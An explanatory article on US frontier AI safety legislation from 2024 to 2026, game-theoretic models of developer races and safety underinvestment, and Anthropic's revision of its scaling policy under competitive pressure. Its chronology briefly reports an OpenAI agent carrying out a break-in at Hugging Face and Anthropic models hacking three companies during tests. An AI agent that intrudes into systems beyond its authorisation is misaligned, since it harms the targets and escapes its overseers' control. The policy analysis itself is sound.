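# AI safety laws and the race between developers, 2024 to 2026

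## The worry about an AI race and the turn to law

An AI race is a competition among companies or countries to build more capable artificial intelligence before their rivals. Many researchers, lawmakers and heads of AI companies worry that it pushes developers to release systems faster than they can make them safe. In 2023 the main American response was a set of promises that companies made to the White House. By late 2026 California, New York and Illinois had enacted safety laws for the most powerful systems. Members of Congress had introduced several competing federal bills, but none had become law.

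Race dynamics is the pressure to move faster or spend less on safety because rivals may get ahead. For example, two companies might each have a new AI system almost ready for sale, and each would like to work for three more months on safeguards, meaning any measures that reduce the chance or the harm of an AI failure or misuse, such as testing, access limits, monitoring or security. If only one company waits, it loses customers and investors to the other. Both can foresee this, so each may release early, even though both would prefer that they both wait. This can happen even if neither company is reckless. Law is relevant because it could require both companies to wait the same three months.

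People disagree about how closely the real industry resembles the story. Senator Bernie Sanders's office, promoting his bill to ban the most advanced systems, accused companies of "racing to develop more and more advanced AI without proper safety precautions", according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). Some company leaders have come close to agreeing. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slower pace, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). President Trump replied two days later that talk of AI destroying the world was a "hoax" and that strong regulation would bankrupt the industry.

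Between countries, the same reasoning often leads to the opposite conclusion. Brad Smith of Microsoft argued in 2023 that the United States must not slow down, because China would race ahead. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* contrasted his view with polls from the time. If Smith is right, a law that slows only American developers puts the United States in the same position as a company that waits while its competitors continue.

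### The developers and the basic terms

The five American companies that matter most here are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google, Meta, and Elon Musk's xAI. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists all five among the firms that a leading federal draft would cover. Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, build competing systems.

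These companies build and sell access to models, which are programs that learn their behaviour from large amounts of data instead of following rules written by programmers. What a model learns is stored in its weights, a very long list of numbers that training adjusts step by step. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's access limits and monitoring, so theft of weights counts as a safety problem as well as a commercial loss.

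Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Most US AI safety laws and bills use it to define frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, as those whose training took more than 10^26 operations. Ten thousand chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, would need about 116 days to do that many. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model of this size. Compute is a practical measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the finished model will be able to do, but it is only a rough guide to how dangerous the model will be.

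An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps, with little human direction between steps. An agent asked to fix a fault in a company's software may read the code, run tests, change a file and run the tests again before any person looks. A connected system is one that can read from or act on the internet, other software, accounts or physical equipment. The two terms overlap but are not the same. A chatbot that looks up and summarises web pages is connected but hardly an agent, and a developer can run an agent in a sandbox, a sealed test environment, with no outside connection. Connection can make mistakes more harmful, because an agent with access to a bank account or a server can do damage without a person first acting on its answer.

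### Promises, bills and statutes

Many AI developers have published a safety framework, a written plan for finding, measuring and reducing severe risks from their models. Developers can rewrite these plans themselves. Where no law requires a plan, breaking it can lead to complaints from customers and journalists but little else.

A voluntary agreement with government adds a second party and some publicity. Six technology executives signed one with Trump in September 2026, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose measures the Associated Press describes as largely voluntary in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Such agreements can be less voluntary in practice than the word suggests, because a company will find it hard to refuse a request from a government that can take its product off the market by other means. Trump's executive order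 of 2 June 2026 invited developers to show the government new models before release and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, as MeriTalk noted in *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Yet in the same month the administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models from the public (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The models stayed offline worldwide for 18 days, according to Rasser (2026) in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the administration's arrangements a "de facto" licensing system.

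A bill is a proposed law and binds nobody. Its sponsors may first circulate a discussion draft for comment. Once introduced, a federal bill normally needs approval from a committee, then from both the House and the Senate, and then the president's signature. Most bills don't complete these steps. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that the House Science Committee had approved eleven AI bills in July and that the full House had voted on none of them. The Senate can advance a bill faster by unanimous consent, but a single objection blocks it. On 16 September Senator John Kennedy sought unanimous consent for a bill requiring an emergency "kill switch" in advanced models, and Senator Rand Paul objected, as A News reported in *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

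A statute is a bill that has become law, though its duties may begin later. California's frontier law has been in force since January 2026. New York's has been enacted and takes effect in January 2027. Illinois will require yearly outside audits from 2028, according to Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. An executive order, by contrast, directs federal agencies, and the next president can revoke it.

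NPR reported in *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026) that by March 2026 states had passed dozens of AI laws, on subjects from child safety to whistleblowers, while Congress was deadlocked. Some of the sponsors were Republicans at odds with President Trump. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, told NPR that a one-line memo from the administration had kept his transparency bill from reaching a vote.

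Even a statute may contain duties that nobody can enforce. An enforceable duty has four parts: a defined obligation, a way to detect a breach, an authority with the power to act, and a sanction. A speed limit has all four: the number on the sign, the radar, the police and the fine. A law telling AI developers to "act responsibly" would lack the first part, because no court could determine where responsibility ended. A ban on concealing dangerous test results would lack the second if no outsider could see the results. One policy proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), puts common standards first for this reason, arguing that without them regulators have nothing to require and examiners have nothing to enforce.

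These four parts bear directly on the race, because a developer that obeys a rule its rivals can quietly ignore is no better off than a company that waits alone without one.

### Chronology, 2023 to 2026

- July 2023: Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, give the White House voluntary safety commitments.
- October 2023: President Biden orders developers to report very large training runs; Trump revokes the order in January 2025.
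- August 2024: The European Union's AI Act enters into force, with duties that begin in stages.
- September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoes SB 1047, an early state bill on frontier safety.
- July 2025: The Senate votes 99–1 to drop a moratorium on state AI laws, a defeat that Lennett (2026) recounts in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*.
- September 2025: Newsom signs the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, the first state law of its kind.
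- December 2025: New York enacts its RAISE Act, and Trump signs an executive order aimed at state AI laws.
- 20 March 2026: The White House asks Congress to override state AI laws that it considers unduly burdensome.
- 4 June 2026: Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, release a 269-page draft, which Broadband Breakfast summarised in *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).
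- 16 July 2026: Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, discloses a break-in; OpenAI admits five days later that its own agent was responsible.
- 21 July 2026: Senator Mark Warner introduces a bill on testing models before release, one of several that Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) list in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.
- 23 July 2026: Obernolte and Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act, a "national, risk-based framework" in the words of Obernolte's office, in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).
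- 23 July 2026: Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduce the AI Kill Switch Act, which Lieu's office announced in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026).
- 30 July 2026: Anthropic discloses that its models hacked three companies during security tests.
- 23 September 2026: Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveil their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, as Scripps News reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).
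- 29 September 2026: Trump and six executives sign the White House Accord.
- 3 November 2026: Democrats win both houses of Congress.
- 10 November 2026: Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduce the American AI Security Act, which would make government review before release compulsory.
- 1 December 2026: Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte.

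### Public opinion and the missing federal statute

In September 2026 the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research found that 64% of American adults think AI is developing "too fast", 27% think the pace is about right and 8% think it is too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans chose "too fast". Roughly eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The Pew Research Center had found almost the same split in February, with 63% saying AI was advancing too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly and 16% unsure, as reported in *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026).

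*Exclusive poll* (2023), published by Axios, had already found that 72% of voters preferred slowing AI down and 8% preferred speeding it up. The drop from 72% to 64% is not good evidence that this concern has eased, because the questions differ and the think tank behind the earlier poll favours a cautious approach. Gallup (2026) found attitudes towards AI worsening this year after two years of improvement.

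People are less sure who should slow AI development. When Fox News asked voters in December 2025 who should oversee AI, 28% chose the industry itself, 26% state governments and 24% Congress (*Voters say go slow on AI development*). Most people also don't want development to stop. CBS News found in *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) that the public wants AI development to slow down but also wants the United States to develop AI faster than China. It would be hard to do both unless China slows down too.

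*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The vote is weaker evidence of demand for a frontier-safety law than the 56% suggests, because the poll question combined AI with data centers. The exit polls that CBS News described in *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) showed large majorities against having a data center in their own community, and that opposition is at least as much about land, power and water as about frontier models.

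As of 4 December 2026, the United States has no comprehensive federal statute on frontier AI safety. The Associated Press reported that day that lawmakers had no clear consensus on the core of a bill or on preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Pending bills will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, a bill would then need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and 67 Senate votes and 290 House votes to override a presidential veto. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats. If every Democrat backed a bill, it would still need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto by Trump would require eleven Republican senators and as many as 31 House Republicans.

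## How competition can reduce investment in safety

A company that sells a dangerous product usually loses money, because customers leave, injured people sue and regulators step in. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argue that these pressures also act on AI developers, but more weakly. Buyers cannot judge the safety of a complex model, and developers cannot measure it well. Much of the harm would fall on people who never bought the product, a problem that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes. And since no company can pay out more than it owns, a developer has little financial reason to worry about damages that exceed its assets.

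Even without rivals, a developer would underinvest in safety for these reasons. Competition adds another reason, since rivals can release while the developer waits. Researchers have built formal models to work out how much safety a developer would give up to avoid waiting, and whether a law could restore it.

### A race with one winner

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. Precautions slow a team down, so a weaker team can beat a stronger one by taking fewer of them. The larger µ is, the more capability matters and the less a team gains by skimping on precautions.

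The winner's AI then works as intended with probability s, the winner's level of safety, and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s. A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. They thought AI research in 2013 was close to the case where no team knows any capability, even its own. In that case, all teams choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the extra chance is worth εse/µ. But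 the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and then lowering its safety only adds ε to the risk of disaster, an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when s = µ/(en).

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses safety s = x/(en − e + 1), so the weakest teams take the most risk. If every team knows every capability, the result depends on Δ, the gap between the best team and the second best. The second team can overtake a leader with safety s only by lowering its own safety to s − Δ. Its expected payoff would then be s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it let the leader win. Overtaking no longer benefits the second team once the leader's safety is as low as Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level and takes almost no precautions when it is barely ahead.

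| What teams know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Probability of disaster, small µ | Probability of disaster, larger µ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capability at all | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en), if µ < en | 0 |
| Only their own, x | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − µn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)), if µ < en − e + 1 | (en − e + 1)^n / ((n + 1)µ^n) |
| Everyone's | Δ/e | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)), if µ < e | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)^(n+1) / (e(n + 1)µ^n) |

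With µ = 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Teams know no capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every column, the risk is higher with five teams than with two, and greater enmity increases it for either number. The exception is that five teams can be less dangerous than two when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. At µ = 6 and e = 0.5, the risk is about 2% with two teams but 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks with safety and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak.

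Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams in their model are safest when they know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team that learns it is weak, or only just ahead, has more reason to take risks with safety.

Nobody can measure µ or e for the real industry, so the model's percentages are useless as forecasts, but the direction of each effect is more useful. Armstrong and colleagues, whose model contains no regulator, suggested merging teams, building trust between them and steering research towards methods in which risk-taking brings little advantage.

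### Two companies and a penalty

In this example, two companies have new systems almost ready, and each can either keep its planned safeguards or cut them to release sooner. Each cell below gives the company's profit in invented units.

| | Rival keeps safeguards | Rival cuts safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps safeguards | 6 | 2 |
| Company cuts safeguards | 8 | 3 |

If a company's rival keeps its safeguards, the company earns 6 by keeping its own and 8 by cutting them. If the rival cuts its safeguards, the company earns 2 by keeping its own and 3 by cutting them. Cutting earns more in both cases. The rival faces the same choice, so both cut and each earns 3, although each would have earned 6 if both had kept their safeguards.

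Now suppose the law fines a company for cutting its safeguards. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance that the regulator detects and punishes the violation. Cutting earns a company an extra 2 if its rival keeps its safeguards and an extra 1 if its rival cuts them, so an expected penalty above 2 makes cutting unprofitable in either case. Both companies then keep their safeguards, pay no fines, and earn 6 instead of 3. This is one reason a profit-seeking company might sincerely ask for a binding rule.

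With a weaker expected penalty of 1.5, each company does best by doing the opposite of the other. If its rival keeps its safeguards, a company earns 6.5 by cutting its own and 6 by keeping them. If the rival cuts, the company earns 1.5 by cutting too and 2 by keeping its safeguards. One company will probably cut, treat the fine as a business expense and earn 6.5, while its law-abiding competitor earns 2.

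Detection matters as much as the size of the fine. If regulators catch one violation in four, the fine must exceed 8 to bring the expected penalty above 2. That is more than a company earns in the best outcome in the table, so a company with no other assets could not pay it. If regulators caught half of all violations, a fine above 4 would be enough. Audits and incident reports can therefore strengthen deterrence by helping regulators detect violations.

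### A company beyond the law's reach

Suppose instead that the law covers only one of the two companies, because the other operates abroad or falls below a size threshold. The uncovered company still cuts its safeguards, since the law doesn't change its incentives. The covered company earns 2 if it keeps its safeguards and 3 minus the expected penalty if it cuts them, so it obeys if the expected penalty exceeds 1. This makes the law easier to enforce against it than when both companies are covered. But if it obeys, it earns 2 while its rival earns 8, whereas each would have earned 3 without the law.

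Whether a safety law that binds only some companies makes the public safer depends on where the danger comes from. If each company's systems cause their own accidents, one careful company is better than none. If only the first company to finish matters, as in the Armstrong model, the company with fewer precautions may win because of the law. Lawmakers can extend their reach by making compliance a condition of selling in their market, but a company that does not need that market can ignore the condition. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that regulation can sometimes control such a race within a state but has much more trouble doing so beyond its borders. The dispute about Chinese developers is largely about this cross-border case.

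*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers racing from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to use for making models more capable. In the baseline, they use 50%, finish in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. A common rule set to maximise their joint payoff would cut the share to 0.06%, lengthen the race to 69 months and lower the risk to 6%. If one developer adopts the 0.06% share alone, its rivals cut theirs only to 35% and the risk falls to 57%. Acting alone achieves about 27% of what the common rule would.

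The 75% starting risk is a judgment from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan presents the calculation as an illustration. At a starting risk of 25%, the difference between racing and the common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. The benefit of a common rule therefore depends heavily on how dangerous the technology is to begin with, which is what people in the industry disagree about most.

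### Rules on safeguards and rules on speed

In the two-company example, keeping safeguards and waiting are the same thing. Gan separates them, and the result is discouraging for laws that regulate safeguards alone. A competing developer accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the cumulative hazard, the danger added up over the whole period, by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

N is the number of developers, and r is the monthly rate at which they discount future profit. κ measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning the main commercial prize, and π is that prize's share of everything at stake. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the threshold is about 8.3% a month. Under a common rule, it is r, or 0.25%. Most of the difference comes from the value of getting ahead. The rest comes from the term Nr, which is larger than r because each developer counts only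 its own share of a danger that all of them bear.

Requiring more safety work does not change that threshold. Gan tested what happens if every developer must raise the share of computing it devotes to safety from 5% to 25%. Developers respond by racing harder, raising capability research from 50% to 75% of their computing, and the risk falls from 75% to about 54%. If there were also a common rule on research, the same safety share would reduce the risk to about 4%. Gan concludes that the White House Accord, which covers controls and audits but not the pace of development, would not slow the race.

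Gan probably understates what safety laws can do by treating safety work as a separate use of computing, because many safeguards take calendar time. A law that requires a month of testing before release delays releases by up to a month for every developer it covers.

### When penalties slow harmless progress

The case against penalties is strongest where the risk is small. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race of many rounds in which developers copy whichever behaviour earns the most. Safe developers pay a cost in each round and advance at speed 1. Unsafe developers avoid the cost and advance at a higher speed v (s in the paper), but run a risk p of a setback that wipes out their gains. In each round, someone may also discover their unsafe behaviour, in which case they earn nothing for that round. This loss works as a simple penalty.

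When the race is short, the final prize outweighs everything else. If all developers are unsafe, they reach it v times as fast but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − p. As a group they do better by being safe when v(1 − p) is less than 1, which means

p > 1 − 1/v.

An individual developer faces a stronger temptation, because an unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe one instead of sharing it. Safe behaviour spreads through the population only when

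p > 1 − 1/(3v).

If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development, these thresholds for the risk of disaster are 33% and 78%. Between them, developers choose to be unsafe although they would all be better off safe, so penalties help. Above 78%, they choose safety without penalties. Below 33%, developers as a group benefit from the faster development, and penalties only slow it down. With more than two developers, the range in which penalties help is wider, because a single unsafe competitor is enough to beat the safe ones.

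In a long race, ordinary earnings along the way matter more than the distant prize, so developers tend to be cautious. Han and colleagues find that developers can be too cautious when the risk of a setback is low, and that less monitoring would then raise welfare.

Welfare in the model is the average payoff of the competing developers, so a catastrophe that killed thousands of outsiders would not reduce it any further. Han and colleagues also considered setbacks that hurt the other competitors, and the thresholds for a short race stayed the same. The 33% is therefore not a tolerable risk of disaster, and a penalty would be justified at a far lower risk if harm to outsiders were counted. The advice to match penalties to danger still holds, and it gives some support to the decision of most American lawmakers to confine their bills to the largest models.

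A law can also put its burden on the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a general-purpose developer that invests in safety first and a specialist that adapts the system and invests afterwards. The two companies share the revenue, and the regulator can set a minimum safety level for either. If the minimum applies only to the specialist, the general-purpose developer may invest less in safety, knowing that the specialist must make up the shortfall.

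Some critics expect regulation mainly to protect established companies from newcomers. In the race models, a law that drove out small competitors would look like a success. Fewer competitors usually means less danger in the Armstrong model, and in Gan's baseline the risk is 53% with two developers and 81% with four. But neither model includes prices, consumer choice or the political power of a company with no rivals, which are what the critics worry about.

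### Cooperation without a law

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote, describe dilemmas like that of the two companies as collective action problems. Let a be a company's payoff when both cooperate, b its payoff when it cooperates alone, c its payoff when it alone defects, and d its payoff when both defect. If p is the probability that the other company cooperates, it makes sense to cooperate when

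pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

From this they derive five factors that make cooperation more likely: greater trust (a higher p), more to gain from mutual restraint, less to lose from holding back alone, less to gain from cheating, and more to lose if everybody cheats.

Trust alone cannot solve the two-company example. With payoffs of 6, 2, 8 and 3, a company expects to earn more by cutting its safeguards, no matter how likely it thinks its rival is to keep its own. Trust can affect the decision only if the payoffs change. Suppose customers punish a company that is alone in cutting safeguards, so that it earns 5 instead of 8. A company then does better by keeping its safeguards if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same.

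Repeated rounds of competition can also help, because each company can threaten to cut its own safeguards for good if the other does. With the original payoffs, a company that cuts first gains 2 in that round but loses 3 in every later round, so restraint can hold if each company values each round more than 40% as much as the one before. The threat works only if the companies can see what their rivals are doing, and only if there is no final round after which retaliation is pointless.

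*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two firms that can change their speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, they race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader pauses at a chosen distance ahead of safety research until either that research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. In that range, a law with modest penalties might achieve a good deal, since it would only need to move the firms from racing to restraint, which they could then sustain.

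Fudenberg and Koh model firms that care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. They point out that firms that also counted the losses to society would restrain themselves more readily. Real firms that ignore those losses may keep racing at levels of risk that the public would not accept.

The same paper reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Armstrong and colleagues about how knowing a rival's progress affects safety. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain. In the Armstrong model, each team makes one choice in one race, so a team that learns about a rival may be tempted to gamble but has no chance to retaliate. Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions seem closer to an industry in which the same few companies release new models every few months. That favours laws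 requiring developers to disclose what they have built internally, though disclosure would help less near a decisive final step.

No common authority can fine states, so their restraint depends on how hostile and how closely matched they are. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a lagging state won't use a risky technology before it catches up if the rivalry is only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) proposes a bargain in which the laggard gives up one dangerous line of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Both sides keep the bargain because they gain from it. When leadership is very valuable, however, the bargain works only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large.

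Askell and colleagues compare two American attempts at industry self-regulation. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants, has a better reputation than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme. They suggest this may be because the nuclear scheme has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose real sanctions, which would mean that self-regulation works best when backed by law.

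### Whether the assumptions fit the AI industry

All these results depend on speed being valuable, and it may be less valuable than the models assume. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that companies entering a market late can copy the leader's research, learn from its customers and wait until the rules are clear. They describe their analysis as one of the more pessimistic scenarios. They also doubt that AI development has a finish line. If it doesn't, a lead may last only until the next release, and falling behind once matters much less than it would in a race with a final winner.

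In Gan's model, if arriving early improves the odds of winning the prize only half as much as in the baseline, developers cut their research share from 50% to 8% and the risk drops from 75% to 49%. If every developer published its findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and developers would slow to the pace of the common rule. But real open releases come late and leave much out, and foreign rivals can read them too. Even in a race without an end, Askell and colleagues expect companies to keep sacrificing safety for speed while the gap between them is small, and to do so less when one of them is well ahead.

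Customers may also reward safety. A bank choosing an AI agent to handle payments has good reason to avoid one that loses money, and a developer known for careful work can charge more. This argument is strong for defects that customers notice, but much weaker for harm to people who are not customers and for rare catastrophes, where customers have no record to judge by until one happens.

Drug companies also gain by reaching the market first, yet they do not compete by abandoning safety tests. Askell and colleagues raise this comparison and argue that drug companies keep testing because regulation, liability and market pressure already make them bear more of the cost of failure. If they are right, the example shows that a race to the bottom is avoidable, and it supports regulation more than it undermines the theory.

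Other researchers consider the models too narrow. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of the field, criticises them for concentrating on winner-takes-all races, when shared safety tests or agreements to spread extraordinary profits could favour cooperation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) acknowledges that its model assumes two identical players who cannot change the pace of safety learning. Such simplifications can shift the results in either direction. Adding competitors usually makes the race worse, while letting companies choose how much to spend on safety research gives them another way to respond.

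In the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a race game were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind, and they also responded to their opponent's last move. Their general attitude to risk alone did not explain this pattern. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which replays a race of this kind with language models as players, gives the rules. A safe move advances a company by 1.0 and an unsafe move by 1.5, the race lasts nine rounds on average, and every unsafe move adds to the chance of losing everything at the end. The experiment with human players supports the idea that people take risks to catch up. But its participants had no boards, lawyers or customers to restrain them, and no investors to press them, so it cannot show how strong the effect is in a company.

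### Talk of a race

Describing AI development as a race may help to make it one. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguish the dangers of an actual race from the dangers of describing AI development as one. They accept that the language reflects real changes, such as competition for scarce researchers and China's declared ambition to lead the field, but worry that it can itself encourage corner-cutting and conflict. Chatham House (2023), the British foreign-policy institute, similarly warned that governments in an aggressive, race-like posture might sidestep ethical limits if an advantage seemed urgent enough.

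Some of those who use this language also profit from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes large technology companies promoting a contest with China in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. It quotes an essay opposing AI safety regulation in which the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". Such interests are a good reason to ask for evidence of how close the competitors are before accepting that a particular safeguard would let them take the lead. They do not make the claims false, however, and Chinese companies do build competing models.

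Whether talk can create a race depends on the payoffs. In the original two-company example it can't, because a company does better by cutting safeguards whatever it believes about its rival. In the version where customers punish a company that cuts alone, the choice depends on what each company expects the other to do. A company that constantly hears that its rivals will do anything to win may put the chance of their restraint below 50% and cut its own safeguards, which gives its rivals good reason to doubt its restraint too. Askell and colleagues therefore put accurate beliefs about the chances of cooperation first among their remedies. Changing the language would take little effort and might help in that situation, but it would not affect a company that gains by cutting safeguards even when it fully trusts its rival.

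## What AI developers have done under competitive pressure

Anthropic is the clearest case of a developer loosening a safety promise because of its rivals. In September 2023 it published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which it built on if-then promises. For example, if a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would introduce stricter safeguards. It also promised not to train or release models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of the policy, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that promise.

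### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic attributes its decision to give up the pledge to a collective action problem. It argues that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does. If one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. This is the two-company example from the previous section, as one of the companies sees it. Anthropic also writes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for, so it gave up the pledge because of what it expected its rivals to do.

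Anthropic was blunter with journalists. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

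Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons other than competition when it announced the new version. It said its capability thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the biology tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. The company also doubted that it could meet the strictest requirements alone. It cited a report in which RAND, a research institute, judged the highest grade of protection against theft of model weights "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

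These two difficulties explain why Anthropic found the old policy hard to follow, but not why it removed the pause. A company that cannot tell whether a model is safe, or cannot protect it, could wait. Anthropic's argument for not waiting depends on what other developers would do in the meantime, so a company with no rivals could not make it, even though it would also lose revenue during a pause.

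The new policy still promises delays, but they now depend on competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it leads the field with a "highly capable" model, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. If one competitor adopts a markedly better safeguard at a cost Anthropic could match, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up but does not promise to delay.

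None of these promises requires a delay when a close rival has weak safeguards, the situation in which the race models predict the most danger. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which case applies. The appendix on competitors remained in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

Critics were angry partly because they had understood the old pledge as binding. One commenter in an online discussion, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy would hold the company to its commitments even when it was tempted to break them. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some of them decided no developer's safety promises were worth anything.

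Researchers at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, also reacted rather negatively at first. But they point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard. Anthropic must now also publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and outside experts must review it in some circumstances. Anthropic weakened a promise about future safeguards, but nobody has shown that this made its models less safe.

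Anthropic had revised the policy before without mentioning competitors. In October 2024 it doubled the longest interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had favoured frequent tests over thorough ones. On 14 May 2025 it stopped requiring its third level of security to withstand sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee intent on stealing the weights, and it declared that level active the same month. The company argued that few employees would be capable of such a theft and that the main threats at that level did not depend on one. A sceptic could suspect that Anthropic relaxed the requirement because it would soon have to meet it, and the published policy is consistent with either explanation.

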